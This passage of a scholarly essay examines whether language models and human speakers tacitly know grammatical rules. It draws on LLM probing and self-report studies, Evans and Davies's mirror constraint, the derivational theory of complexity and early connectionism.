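ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

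and its stated preference, ΔMeta, as the corresponding difference between the log probabilities of the answers favouring S₁ and S₂. When a question presented both sentences, they averaged over the two possible orders.

Every model beat chance by both methods, but the two methods often gave different answers about which sentence was better. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger models were more accurate when asked. Answers that only reported the probabilities would not be more accurate than the probabilities, so the larger models must also have been using something else.

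Song and colleagues then tested for introspection. If a model can consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The models included near twins, which had the same design but started training from different random weights. On the 294 pairs on which some models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted its twin's. A second experiment, in which models chose between two continuations of a text, gave the same result.

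This is good evidence that the answers are not reports of the model's own probabilities, but it does not show that answers and probabilities come from separate sources. Two people who grew up in the same village might predict each other's usage as well as their own, even though each judges sentences using their own grammar. Other work on self-access has been more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview, calls the results mixed and cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues gave their models no such training, and they allow that larger closed models might do better.

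The low agreement between the methods is stronger evidence, but it may also arise because probability is an imperfect measure of grammatical knowledge. A common mistake can be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, used 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese to test a theory of how grammar and meaning together determine probability. As the theory predicted, probability did not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were not matched in meaning. Minimal pairs remove much of this problem, so it can explain only part of the disagreement Song and colleagues found.

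Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a distinction inside the models that neither measure captures well. They studied six base models, which are trained only to predict text. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's activations to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had classified. Given a random grammatical sentence and a random ungrammatical one from a standard collection, the probe ranked the grammatical one higher in 71 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Ranking by probability put the grammatical one higher in about 58 to 62 per cent.

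The probe was also more accurate than the models' stated judgements, for every model and every English test set. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47). The models' activations therefore carry information about grammaticality that their answers do not fully reflect. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from tens of thousands of labelled sentences and the models had only a few examples in the prompt. A probe also cannot show that a model uses this information.

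Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar distinction in 25 models with an even simpler probe, the direction from the average activations for ungrammatical sentences to the average for grammatical ones. They treat being able to state a verdict as separate from having the distinction, much as Stich separated a speaker's beliefs about sentences from the states behind them. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) goes further, describing base models as apparently unable to judge grammaticality explicitly. That is too strong, since the base models that Song and colleagues tested did better than chance when asked for such judgements.

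### Reciting a rule and applying it

Language models can also state rules of grammar, presumably because their training text includes textbooks and discussions of usage, so in this respect they are more like Stich's linguist than his untrained speaker. If a capable model is told that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English verbs agree with the head noun of their subject, it can add the premise that they do agree this way and conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. By Stich's test, the rule is then inferentially integrated, at least in the form the model states. But the part of the network that favours "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" may have contributed nothing to the inference.

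Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, give examples of language models failing to apply grammatical rules that such models can explain. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The second sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" has to fall within the scope of a word such as "only", and here "only" applies just to Danielle. The model paraphrased both sentences, judged both to be grammatical, and chose the second as clearer, though large models can explain this rule when asked.

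The researchers tested whether an explanation would help by putting one in the prompt before asking for a verdict. They used the English constructions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had done worst on. GPT-4o chose correctly 75.8 per cent of the time with an explanation of an irrelevant construction and 90.2 per cent with the relevant one. Explanations of all the constructions at once gave only 77.8 per cent, so the model did not reliably pick out the right rule among many. The older GPT-3.5 also improved on average, but its accuracy on sentences that test which objects a verb can take fell from 69.7 to 46.7 per cent with the relevant explanation.

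Putting the rule in the prompt would probably not make so much difference if the state that lets a model explain the rule had already been guiding its verdicts. The results therefore suggest that a model can state a rule without applying it. They are not conclusive, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations, and some may have included information that GPT-4o could not have stated itself. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a correct verdict could come from a recited rule, from whatever shapes the model's ordinary predictions, or from both.

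A more direct test would be to disable the parts of a network that make its verbs agree and then ask it for the rule. If it stated the rule correctly but still made agreement errors, the two abilities would depend at least partly on different states. Scheinberg and colleagues changed only the prompt, and Song and colleagues compared only outputs, so neither experiment can show whether the same state underlies both abilities.

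## Evans and Davies: one cause for each rule

To disable the part of a speaker or a network that holds a rule, one must first know what it means for a part to hold a rule. Evans proposed an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Davies refined it. On their account, a single internal state must help to produce every response that falls under the rule. They developed this account mainly for theories of meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, debates about such theories have been about whether speakers know only what the theory implies about whole sentences or also know its axioms.

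### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald.

One theory of this language is a list of a hundred axioms, each giving the truth condition of one sentence. For example, one axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. A structured theory needs only twenty axioms. Ten give the references of the names, for example that "a" refers to John. The other ten give the contributions of the predicates, for example that a sentence made of "F" and a name is true if and only if the person named is bald. The axioms for "a" and "F" together imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Both theories imply the same hundred truth conditions,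 so we can't find out which one speakers know by asking them what the sentences mean.

The theories do make different predictions about learning. Suppose the language gains an eleventh name, "k", and a speaker learns from the sentence "Fk" that it refers to Kate. A speaker with the structured theory needs only one new axiom and can then understand "Gk", "Hk" and the rest on first hearing. A speaker with the list needs ten new axioms, one for each predicate, and has learned only the one for "Fk", so they can't yet understand the other nine sentences.

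Brain damage should also affect the two speakers differently. If the structured speaker loses the name "a", all ten sentences about John become unintelligible and the other ninety are unaffected. The list speaker could lose any set of sentences, and there is no reason those ten should disappear together. Davies later added a test about changes of mind. If a speaker discovers from one sentence that "F" means "tired" rather than "bald", the structured speaker will reinterpret all ten sentences containing "F", while the list speaker will correct only that one.

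These patterns are evidence for tacit knowledge. Evans also said what tacit knowledge is. Roughly, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if and only if the speaker has a disposition such that, for every predicate Φ and property P:

if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ is true of exactly the things that are P, and hears "Φa", then the speaker judges that the utterance is true if and only if John is P.

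He defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with names and predicates exchanged.

The list speaker also has these dispositions in a thin sense, since someone who gets all ten sentences about John right is disposed to treat "a" as a name for John. Evans therefore required "full-blooded" dispositions, meaning underlying states that cause the judgements. Tacit knowledge of the structured theory requires twenty such states, one for each word. Each judgement depends on two of them, and each state helps explain the judgements about ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the list requires a hundred states, each responsible for one sentence.

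Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the brain's workings would decide between the two theories. Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, replied that scientists would have to use the patterns of learning and loss to choose an account of the brain. They may well have to, but those patterns would still be evidence about how the brain works.

### The mirror constraint

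Wright also pointed out that Evans's definitions are circular, because the definition of tacit knowledge for names relies on the one for predicates, which in turn relies on the one for names. He granted that this reflects something true about words, since understanding a name means being able to understand sentences containing it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. But he expected a description of a disposition to specify what it is a disposition to do and when it will show itself, without presupposing another disposition defined in terms of the first.

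Davies's 1987 paper, subtitled *Can a 5% Difference Matter?*, offers a condition that avoids the circle because it mentions only judgements about whole sentences. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, states this condition. If the axioms a theory uses to derive the meanings of some sentences are also enough to derive the meaning of a further sentence, then the states that explain the speaker's judgements about the first sentences must together be enough to explain a judgement about the further one. In Evans's language, the axioms used for "Fb" (Harry is bald) and "Ga" (John is happy) also yield "Gb" (Harry is happy) and "Fa" (John is bald). So if a speaker tacitly knows the structured theory, whatever explains their judgements about the first two sentences must be able to explain judgements about the other two, even if the speaker has never heard them.

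This is a version of what Davies called the mirror constraint, which requires causes in the speaker to be shared where, and only where, the theory's derivations share steps. No axiom of the list helps to derive more than one sentence, so matching the list never requires two of the speaker's judgements to share a cause. Without the "only where" condition, everyone who got the hundred sentences right would therefore count as tacitly knowing the list. The condition excludes a speaker with twenty states, because her judgements share causes where the list's derivations share no steps.

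Davies found that even a perfect match between derivations and causes could be an accident. He imagined a speaker whose brain has a hundred compartments, each storing an explicit statement of what one sentence means. The compartments happen to form a grid, with the sentences about John in one row and those about baldness in one column. Nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences containing his name, "a". The flow along Harry's row helps explain the judgement about "Fb", and the flow down the column for "G" helps explain the judgement about "Ga". Together, these two flows are enough to keep "Gb" working. The causes therefore match the pattern of the structured theory, but intuitively this speaker knows only the list of sentence meanings.

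Davies's remedy was to require the right pattern of revision as well as of loss. If the compartment for "Fb" changes so that the sentence is now about Kate, the other nine sentences in the row are still about Harry, because each compartment stores its own information. In someone who tacitly knows the structured theory, the state that changes underlies all ten sentences, so they all change.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog essay, asks why another case like the nutrients should not defeat the stronger condition. A possible counterexample is a speaker with a device that copies changes along the rows and columns, so that correcting one entry about Harry rewrites the other nine. Loss and revision would then both follow the structured theory, although every judgement would still come from a separate entry. The copier is a shared mechanism, but it works when the speaker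 learns, not when the speaker understands a sentence. An experimenter could reveal this by switching off the copier and altering a single entry. Training might similarly write the same regularity into many separate routes in a neural network.

### A difference of five per cent

The subtitle of Davies's paper refers to a third theory, with twenty-one axioms. In the twenty-axiom theory, the axiom for each predicate also covers how to combine it with a name. In the third theory, the axiom for "F" gives only the condition for "F" to be true of a thing, namely that the thing is bald. A single additional axiom covers combination: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named.

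Wright had noticed that Evans's structured theory contained an axiom of this kind, although none of the twenty states Evans attributed to its speakers corresponded to it. Wright could think of no plausible disposition for this axiom, because anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly.

Learning and loss do not separate the two theories here. Every sentence uses the axiom for combination, so anyone who understands a single sentence has it. A speaker who has mastered three names and four predicates can understand the same twelve sentences on either theory. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies used revision to separate the theories. Suppose a speaker discovers that several sentences containing "F" or "G" are really about the past, so that "Fa" means that John *was* bald. If one state governs combination, the speaker can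 change that state and will then take sentences containing "H" to be about the past as well. If every predicate has its own way of combining with names, the speaker will still take sentences containing "H" to be about the present until they learn otherwise. So the twenty-first axiom has something in the speaker to correspond to, which Wright thought it lacked.

### A processor is enough

Since tacit knowledge does not require stored statements, a machine could tacitly know the structured theory by having one component for each word. Whenever "a" occurs, its component would send the rest of the machine the same signal, which stands for John. The component would do what the axiom for "a" describes without the machine having to read the axiom.

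Davies made this explicit in 1990 with the idea of causal systematicity. Budding quotes his question about any group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern: is there "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them? If so, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. The same system can be systematic relative to one pattern and not another. The nutrient grid is a reminder that the component also has to be of the right kind, since a shared supply line is a common factor too. (Davies went on to argue that networks with distributed representations cannot meet his requirements, and Budding disagrees.)

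Describing a speaker's tacit knowledge in this sense is more specific than describing what the speaker can do and less specific than describing how the speaker does it. David Marr, who studied vision, had distinguished the function a system computes (level 1) from the algorithm that computes it (level 2) and the hardware that runs the algorithm (level 3). In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) proposed a level 1.5, which specifies the information the algorithm draws on. The list speaker and the structured speaker match the same sentences with the same truth conditions, so they are alike at level 1, but they differ at level 1.5. Two structured speakers may be alike at level 1.5 and differ at level 2, if one identifies the name before the predicate and the other identifies the predicate first.

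Level 1.5 fits Chomsky's view that a grammar is real in the speaker but implies nothing about the order of processing. Both parts of this view can be true if the grammar describes the information that the processing uses.

### Whether the content of the axioms matters

Wright objected that, even if a single state helps to explain a speaker's grasp of every sentence containing "a", we could report this without the structured theory. We could keep the list of a hundred truth conditions and add that the same neurophysiological state is involved in the speaker's competence with each sentence containing "a". Since the list would give the meanings and added claims of this kind would give the causal structure, we would not need an axiom stating what "a" refers to.

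The nutrient case suggests a reply to Wright. His added claim is true of the speaker with the hundred compartments, because the flow along one row is involved in all the sentences containing "a", so it doesn't distinguish that speaker from one who has the structured theory. To distinguish them, one would have to add that a certain change to the state would make all ten sentences be about Harry instead of John, another would make them be about Kate, and so on. These additions describe a state that supplies the person the sentence is about, as does the axiom for "a". The axiom's content is therefore a specification of what the state contributes, which the bare claim that some state is involved omits, and not an extra cause alongside the state.

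Alexander Miller also defends Davies in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997). According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, he replies to Wright that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it yields the meanings of sentences, whatever its axioms are about. This reply shows that a theory subject to the mirror constraint can be a theory of meaning, but by itself it doesn't show that speakers have states corresponding to reference, so the reply from revision is stronger.

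Wright preferred to begin by asking how a device could do what speakers do. He compared speakers to pigeons, which can find their way home from places they have never seen. An engineer could write a program that computes a flight direction from what a pigeon can sense, and could then ask whether real pigeons embody that program, without supposing that they believe it. Wright thought the states that embody the program need not correspond one-to-one with its axioms, but he admitted that someone would have to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information.

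The missing explanation is a serious gap because many programs would send a pigeon in the same directions. If the physical states can correspond to the axioms in any way, there is no fact about which program the pigeon embodies. Miller argues that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint, and it is difficult to see what else would single out one program. A weaker form of Wright's point about correspondence is worth keeping. A state that plays the part of an axiom may be spread over many neurons, as long as it changes and has its effects as a unit.

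Another objection is that the criterion is too generous. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagined a person who carries a spare heart and unknowingly uses it for experiments. When the person is asked what will happen to somebody who climbs three flights of stairs, unconscious mechanisms put the spare heart under a similar load, and an answer about heart rate comes to mind. The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of answers, and changing any one of them would change those answers together. Each feature therefore plays the causal role of an axiom in a theory of hearts. Heal concluded that, on Davies's account, the person has a tacit theory of the heart simply because they have a heart to experiment on.

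Heal was discussing how people predict one another's thoughts, and she wanted to show that on this account there is no real difference between using a theory of minds and using one's own mind as a model. The consequence is easier to accept for grammar, because the criterion was meant to identify what is at work inside a system, and the spare heart does help produce the person's answers. The example still counts against treating the criterion as a full account of knowledge. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further, denying that such states are any form of knowledge because they have no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. Evans largely agreed about the facts, since he held that these states are cut off from the speaker's beliefs, but he still used the word "knowledge" for them.

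### From meaning to agreement

Evans wrote of tacit knowledge of "the syntactic and semantic rules of the language", so he did not restrict the idea to meaning. Applying it to grammar changes the outputs from judgements about truth conditions to verdicts on strings, or choices between forms such as "is" and "are". The axioms become grammatical rules and facts about individual words. Davies required a system's inputs and outputs to represent something. For agreement, it is enough that they can represent grammatical facts, such as that a noun is plural.

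English agreement provides a close counterpart to Evans's language. Take ten subject phrases, such as "the key", "the keys", "the box" and "the boxes", and ten verbs, such as "be", "have" and "shine". Choosing the present-tense form of each verb after each subject makes a hundred cases. Here are three grammars that give the right form in every case:

- The list has a hundred entries, such as that "be" takes the form "are" after "the keys".
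- The twenty-rule grammar has ten rules that mark the subjects as singular or plural, and ten that give each verb its own instructions, such as to use "are" after a plural subject and "is" after a singular one.
- The twenty-one-rule grammar has the same ten rules for subjects, ten rules that give only the singular and plural forms of each verb, and one general rule, that the verb takes the form that matches the number of its subject.

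Only the last of these contains the linguist's rule of agreement. The five per cent difference is therefore what is in dispute when someone asks whether a speaker knows that verbs agree with their subjects.

The mirror constraint determines which cases must share a cause. On both shorter grammars, the ten cases with "the keys" must share whatever marks that phrase as plural, and the ten cases with "be" must share whatever supplies the forms of that verb. On the twenty-one-rule grammar, all hundred cases must also share a mechanism that matches the verb to the subject.

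This makes the general rule hard to detect. Suppose an experimenter finds the state that marks "the keys" as plural and changes it to singular before the verb is chosen. All ten verbs should switch to the singular, whether one general rule uses the marking or ten separate rules do. That result would rule out the list, but it would not show that there is a general rule. To show that, the experimenter would have to change the step from number to verb form. If a change that gave "be" the wrong form did the same to "have" and "shine", without affecting how subjects are marked, that would be evidence of a single rule.

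Changing a rule can also distinguish the two grammars for strings of "very", which agree on every string. Each grammar has one rule that produces a one-word string and another that adds a word. Every longer string uses both rules, so the two grammars share rules between strings in the same way. But if the first rule produced "so" instead of "very", the grammar that adds words on the left would produce "very very so", and the one that adds them on the right would produce "so very very". Quine was right that verdicts on the original strings could never decide between the grammars. If one could change the corresponding state in a speaker, though, the new strings would provide the kind of evidence he asked for.

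Wright's objection is also somewhat weaker when applied to syntax. He suggested that shared causes might show only that speakers are sensitive to sentence structure, not that they have states concerned with meaning. But a rule of agreement is itself about structure, so sensitivity to the right structure is what the rule requires.

The criterion still requires a choice of which cases to count as falling under one rule. If each case has its own rule, every entry in a list is trivially the common cause of its one case. A computer's power supply meets the criterion if all cases fall under one rule, since it is a common cause of everything the computer does. But the power supply corresponds to no rule of grammar, because changing it doesn't change grammatical number while leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Changing a mechanism for agreement should affect "the keys are here" but not "the keys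 fell", since "fell" has the same form after any subject.

Between these extremes, how finely the mechanisms must be divided depends on the grammar. "The keys to the cabinet are here", "the keys that he lost are here" and "are the keys here?" put different material between the subject and the verb, or reverse their order. If a grammar derives the verb form in all three by one rule, a speaker who tacitly knows that grammar must use one mechanism to choose the verb form in all three. The speaker may still need different mechanisms to find the subject, because that is a separate part of the derivation. If questions had their own mechanism for choosing the verb form, the speaker would not tacitly know the general rule, but might know a narrower rule for statements and another for questions.

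## Grammatical derivations as steps in real-time processing

Evans and Davies require the cases under one rule to share a cause, but do not require the causes to act in a particular order. On a stronger view, listeners carry out the steps of a grammatical derivation in order each time they understand a sentence. If they do, a sentence with a longer derivation should take longer to understand, or at least be harder. Psychologists called this prediction the derivational theory of complexity and tested it repeatedly in the 1960s.

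By 1965 Chomsky denied that derivations describe what speakers and hearers do, but he had earlier helped to suggest the prediction. *Order and Structure* (Phillips 1996) traces it to a 1963 paper by Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller. They wrote that transformational grammar would be more plausible as a psychological model if people's performance depended on the number and complexity of a sentence's transformations, the rules that turn one sentence structure into another. They thought such a result could support their model but did not say that the model depended on it.

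### One extra transformation

Compare "the secretary has typed the paper" with "the paper has been typed by the secretary". In Chomsky's grammar of 1957, both start from the same structure:

the secretary – Present + have + en – type – the paper

The passive rule from Stich's example turns this into:

the paper – Present + have + en + be + en – type – by + the secretary

Another rule then attaches each ending to the verb after it, so that "Present + have" becomes "has", "en + be" becomes "been" and "en + type" becomes "typed". The active sentence also needs this rule, so the two derivations differ by exactly one transformation. "The paper has not been typed by the secretary" adds a second transformation, for negation, and "hasn't the paper been typed by the secretary?" adds a third.

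A prediction about time needs further assumptions, which Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, set out. The grammar must be correct. Listeners must work back from the words they hear to the deep structure, the level at which "the secretary" is the subject of both sentences, by running the transformations in reverse. And they must perform these operations one at a time, each at a fixed cost. Then

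time = base time + cost of passive + cost of negation + …

with one term for each transformation in the sentence's derivation.

### Early support

Miller and McKean (1964) showed subjects a sentence and asked them to convert it mentally into a related one, such as its passive, before calling up a list in which to find the result. They timed only the reading and the conversion, and subtracted the time for trials that required no conversion. The remaining times, in seconds, were:

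| From | To active | To negative | To passive | To passive negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | – | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Negative | 0.40 | – | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Passive | 0.88 | 1.83 | – | 0.40 |
| Passive negative | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.44 | – |

Negating an active sentence took 0.39 seconds, making it passive took 0.74, and doing both took 1.14, almost exactly the sum. The fit is worse for conversions between negatives and passives, which took about 1.8 seconds although the times for the separate steps add up to about 1.3.

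Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett, who reviewed these experiments in a 1974 book, objected that Miller and McKean had miscounted. "John didn't see Mary" needs an extra transformation to insert "do", and they held that the passive must apply before negation. Converting the sentence to "Mary wasn't seen by John" would then take four steps instead of one: remove "do", remove the negation, apply the passive and restore the negation. Phillips accepts the extra transformation but argues that the conversion needs only two steps, because the passive can apply without first removing the negation. His recount reduces the typical error in the predicted times from 0.22 to 0.17 seconds. The gain is modest because he estimated the time needed to insert "do" from the same data and counted it only when neither sentence was a plain active.

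The task is a bigger problem, because understanding a sentence does not normally involve converting it into another one. McMahon (1963) gave subjects a more natural task, judging whether statements such as "seven precedes thirteen" and "thirteen is preceded by seven" were true. Passives and negatives each took longer, and the two delays again roughly added up. But response times also depended on whether the statement was true. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, reports that people typically take longer over true negative sentences than over false ones, although the transformations are the same. Psychologists therefore had to add a separate account of how people decide whether a sentence is true.

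Savin and Perchonock (1965) measured memory instead of time. Their subjects heard or read a sentence and then eight unrelated words, and then recalled the sentence followed by as many of the words as they could. They recalled fewer words after sentences with more transformations, as if each transformation took up room in short-term memory. Glucksberg and Danks (1969) repeated the result but found that the delay before subjects began recalling the words predicted their success better than the number of transformations did. More complex sentences took longer to recall, which gave subjects more time to forget the words. This undermines the evidence that transformations take up memory, but the longer recall times still fit the theory's original prediction that transformations take time.

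### The contrary results

The best-known contrary result comes from Slobin (1966), who read sentences aloud, showed a picture and timed how long subjects took to say whether the sentence was true of it. For reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the one acting, subjects took longer on passives such as "the cat is being chased by the dog" (1.16 seconds) than on the corresponding actives (1.02 seconds). For non-reversible sentences such as "the flowers are being watered by the girl", actives and passives both took 0.75 seconds. Yet both kinds of passive have the same derivation, so undoing the passive should have added time for both.

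Phillips attributes Slobin's result to the timing, which began only after subjects had heard the whole sentence and had probably done most of the processing. Many of the non-reversible sentences were also absurd when false ("the girl is being watered by the flowers"), so subjects could answer without using the picture. Forster and Olbrei (1973) rapidly presented written sentences and asked subjects whether they were intelligible and grammatical. Berwick and Weinberg report that passives took longer than actives in this experiment, and that reversibility made no difference once Forster and Olbrei controlled for plausibility. Slobin's result is therefore weak evidence that listeners skip the passive transformation.

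Other contrary results depended on the grammar of the time. That grammar derived "the red house is on fire" from "the house which is red is on fire", so the shorter sentence should have been harder, but subjects found it easier. "Fido was kissed" supposedly required an extra step to delete the agent, yet it was easier than "Fido was kissed by Tom". Linguists later gave up most of these derivations on syntactic grounds, and Phillips concludes that none of the pairs still counts against the theory. The revisions don't support the theory either, because a pair that differs by no transformation can't show that transformations take time.

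As linguists revised the grammar, psychologists also had to keep reinterpreting their experiments, including those with favourable results. Negation was a transformation in Chomsky's 1957 grammar, but in his 1965 grammar it was part of the deep structure. As Fortis explains, the times Miller and McKean measured might then reflect the complexity of deep structures instead of the number of transformations.

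A third group of results concerns the link between the grammar and the processor. "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" is almost impossible to follow. "The first shot fired by the tired soldier bitten by the mosquito missed" is much easier, although its derivation includes two passives. The first sentence nests one clause inside another inside a third, which is hard for independent reasons, so the pair would refute the theory that listeners run derivations only if derivations alone determined difficulty. Phillips argues that proponents of the theory need only claim that each step adds some difficulty, which other sources of difficulty can outweigh. The example is consistent with that claim, but the claim is harder to test because an experimenter has to hold the other sources constant.

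Fodor, Bever and Garrett themselves wrote that the evidence "fails to yield a decisive resolution", but they thought that listeners probably recover a sentence's structure by rules of thumb rather than by undoing transformations. The experiments did provide evidence for the structures. When people hear a click during a sentence, they often misjudge where it came, and their errors differ between "the general defied the troops to fight" and "the general desired the troops to fight". "Defy" and "desire" differ in the same way as Chomsky's "persuade" and "expect".

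If listeners use only rules of thumb, it is unclear what the grammar does. Fodor, Bever and Garrett suggested that it might be a library of information that listeners consult when those rules fail. Berwick and Weinberg thought it odd for people to have two unrelated systems for the same structures.

### Changing the grammar, the processor or both

Joan Bresnan proposed a different grammar in 1978, in which the passive is not a transformation. The mental dictionary has two entries for a verb such as "sing". The active entry tells the listener that the subject sings the object, and the passive entry, "be sung", that someone sings the subject. In either case the listener retrieves an entry and matches it to the sentence. If retrieval takes the same time for both entries, passives need not take longer. Bresnan kept transformations for questions such as "what did John sing?", in which the question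 word can be any distance from the position where it is understood. (Berwick and Weinberg present Slobin's result as a main reason for her proposal, but Phillips notes that she did not use it to argue for her analysis of the passive and knew of Forster's contrary findings.)

Berwick and Weinberg kept the transformation but changed the processor. They adapted a parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, by the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus. It can examine the phrase it is building, the larger phrase or clause above it and usually the next three items of input. When it recognises a passive verb from "be" and the participle ending, it attaches the verb and puts the displaced noun phrase into object position in the same step. Undoing the passive therefore requires more machinery but no more time. In "the eggplant was kissed", the eggplant is unlikely to be doing the kissing,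 so the parser can identify it early as the probable object and hold it ready for that position. In a reversible passive, the parser has no such clue and has to go back for the noun phrase, which takes an extra step.

The same parser could instead fit Forster and Olbrei's result. If it had no information about which subjects a verb can plausibly take, it would need the extra step for all passives. A model that can fit either result is supported by neither, but Berwick and Weinberg wanted to demonstrate this flexibility. They concluded that timing experiments cannot be used to choose between grammars without independent evidence about which operations the mind can perform in parallel and how long each one takes.

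Phillips holds that the grammar and the parser are the same system. The traditional objection was that a transformational derivation starts from a deep structure, which a listener does not yet have. A listener using only such a grammar would have to generate sentences more or less at random until one matched the input. Phillips avoids this problem with a grammar that builds sentences from left to right, in the order people hear the words, so that each word narrows down the possible derivations. His evidence is mainly syntactic, such as conflicts between tests for which words form a phrase. He also argues that the old timing experiments never refuted a close relation between grammar and parser.

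In *Derivational Order in Syntax*, Phillips and Lewis (2013) call Phillips's earlier slogan "the parser is the grammar" misleading, because understanding speech also involves deciding which structures fit the incoming sounds. They propose a single structure-building system that people use in both speaking and listening. They regard the usual story of how the derivational theory of complexity was defeated as "somewhat stylized history", though they do not claim that experiments confirmed the theory.

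Most current derivational grammars build sentences from the most deeply embedded words upwards, which in English often means starting near the end. Taken literally, this is probably the opposite of the order in which people speak and listen. Phillips and Lewis think linguists should look for grammars whose derivations follow that order, since people seem to have only one way of assembling a given sentence. As evidence, they mention that reading backwards is extremely difficult, and that people who misread a sentence often seem to return to the error and work forwards again. They admit that this evidence is limited. It also supports a consistent order of assembly more directly than the claim that the grammar does the assembling, because, as they acknowledge, a separate system might build the same structures.

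Hunter (2019), in *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*, suggests that a person who understands a sentence grasps its whole derivation, represented as a tree that shows which expressions combine to form which others. The person need not work through these combinations in order. Using small artificial examples, Hunter shows that two grammars can build the same final structures by different operations and still make different predictions about how hard sentences are and which grammar a child would learn. Derivations can therefore have testable consequences even if people don't carry them out step by step.

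### Shared causes without ordered steps

Evans and Davies's criterion, like Peacocke's level 1.5, does not specify the order of processing. A listener could have one mechanism that interprets the subject of every passive as the object of the verb, and that mechanism could run in parallel with many others. By the mirror constraint, such a listener could tacitly know the passive rule even if passives took no longer to process than actives.

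Berwick and Weinberg's parser uses the same operation for every passive verb, whereas Bresnan's listener retrieves a separate entry for each familiar verb. A general rule relates active entries to passive ones, but if it has already been applied before the listener hears the sentence, it resembles the device that copies changes between the entries of Evans's list speaker. Understanding "the Messiah was sung by John" and "the paper was typed by John" would then involve no shared state corresponding to the passive rule. Both models can predict equal processing times for actives and passives, so timing might never distinguish them. However, disrupting the parser's operation would impair all passives, while damaging one of Bresnan's entries would impair only one verb's passives.

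Ordered steps do not guarantee shared causes either. A machine could store a complete derivation for each of a million sentences and replay the right one, step by step, whenever it received a sentence. It would take longer over passives and longer still over negative passives, as the derivational theory of complexity predicts. But no state would be common to all its passives, so it would not tacitly know the passive rule in Davies's sense. So even if the experiments of the 1960s had fully confirmed the theory, they would not have shown that speakers meet his criterion.

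### Measuring depth in a network

A transformer has no close counterpart to a listener's reaction time, because every word passes through the same number of layers whatever the sentence's structure. An analogous test would find the layer at which the network determines who did what. An experimenter could give the network "the dog has chased the cat" and "the cat has been chased by the dog", each followed by text whose next word depends on which animal did the chasing. At each layer, the experimenter would replace the relevant activations with those from a sentence in which the animals had swapped roles, and see whether the prediction changed. If the network undid transformations one after another, it should determine the roles in a later layer for the passive than for the active, and later still for sentences in which it had to undo more transformations to identify the roles.

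The experimenter would also have to show that one step depends on another. If disrupting the state that marks "the cat" as the grammatical subject did not change the network's predictions about who did the chasing, the network would not be working out the roles from the grammatical subject, which reversing the derivation would require. Passives are also longer than actives and less common in most text, and either difference, rather than a transformation, might delay the result.

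Berwick and Weinberg's difficulty would also arise in this test, because each layer performs many operations at once. The network might undo the passive in parallel with other work, so the roles could become fixed at the same depth in actives and passives. Even if they became fixed later in passives, the network might use a different mechanism for each verb.

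## Connectionism: can a distributed network know a rule?

In the 1980s connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, argued that a system can follow the patterns of a language without having any rules. Their best-known example was a network that learned the past tense of English verbs, which the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland presented in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They offered it as an alternative to the view that speakers store rules as propositions that only a specialised language system can read. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule describes the regular pattern of its cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule isn't stored anywhere in the honeycomb.

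Evans and Davies could accept this comparison, since they do not require a stored statement either. They require a single cause behind all the cases that fall under a rule, so whether the network meets their criterion depends on how it produced its past tenses.

### A network for the past tense

Children seem to learn the English past tense in three stages. At first they use only a few past forms, mostly of common irregular verbs, and usually get them right. Later they can add "-ed" to an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked", but they also start to say "comed" or "camed" where they used to say "came". Finally they recover the irregular forms and keep adding "-ed" to new verbs. Many psychologists took the middle stage as evidence that children had acquired a rule.

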